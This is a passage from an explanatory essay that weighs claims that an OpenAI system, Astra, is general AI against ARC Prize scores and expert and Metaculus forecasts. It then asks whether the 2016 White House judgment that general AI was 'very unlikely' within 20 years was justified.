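The claim relies on one of two scores. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7 percent on its standard set-up and 99.9 percent on a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra is general AI.

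There is a case for accepting the higher score. A person who uses a notebook to solve a long puzzle still gets credit for solving it. If OpenAI's features work like a notebook, it is reasonable to count them as part of the system. But if engineers designed those features for this kind of puzzle, they deserve some of the credit.

Even a perfect score would not settle the question, because unfamiliar games are a small part of what the White House definition covers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra is general AI. Evidence against the claim also came from OpenAI, which reported that month that more than half of its research agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. Agents that need help that often may be very useful, but few employers would consider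 them equal to a competent colleague.

The dispute would be easier to settle if the officials of 2016 had described a test for general AI. Their definition is so broad that sceptics can always look for another task at which an AI system fails, while enthusiasts can point to the many tasks at which it does better than nearly everybody. On a strict reading, the sceptics are right for now.

### Forecasts made since 2022

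Katja Grace and colleagues have repeated their 2016 survey, as the White House had recommended. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. The date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, again meaning machines better than workers at every task, was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before.

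Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about general AI. The question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass several fixed tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stricter question requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many subjects, write computer programs and assemble a complicated model car.

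The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its definition is stricter still for mental work, requiring the machine to be better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Year of survey or forecast | Central date |
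|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that general AI exists, and their median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, which puts the date for even odds later than 2050. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

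The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, relies more on measured trends. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings, or 28 to 32 months at that rate. AI systems would then complete year-long tasks half of the time by late 2028. This assumes that the trend continues and that success at software tasks is some indication of success at other work. Either assumption may be wrong, and a trend this fast would not have to slow much to delay that date by several years.

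### Whether "very unlikely" was right

Holdren and Smith wrote in October 2016 that general AI was very unlikely in the next 20 years. If they meant a 10 percent chance, spread evenly over the period, 5 percentage points covered the decade that has just ended. Since general AI, on the strict reading of the term, has not arrived, the chance for the remaining decade would be 5 out of 95, or about 5 percent.

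Most current forecasts are much higher than that. The Metaculus date of October 2032 implies a better than even chance by 2036. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 28 percent by 2036. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is the easiest to reconcile with the White House view, because a 40 percent chance by 2050 is compatible with a fairly low one by 2036. But their definition is stricter than the White House's, so they would presumably give an earlier date for a machine that only matched an ordinary person.

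It would be unfair to judge the officials' 2016 view by later evidence such as GPT-3. They were right that general AI would not arrive within a few years, and right to predict, in the same letter, that machines would pass people at more and more tasks. But they were too confident about the second decade, because the surveys they had could not support a phrase as strong as "very unlikely".

If general AI arrives by 2036, that will count heavily against the White House's forecast, but if it doesn't, that will do little to show that the officials had good reason to be so sure. An arrival by then is three times as likely under a forecast of 30 percent as under the officials' forecast, taken as 10 percent. The absence of one is only 1.3 times as likely under the officials' forecast as under the higher one (90 percent against 70).
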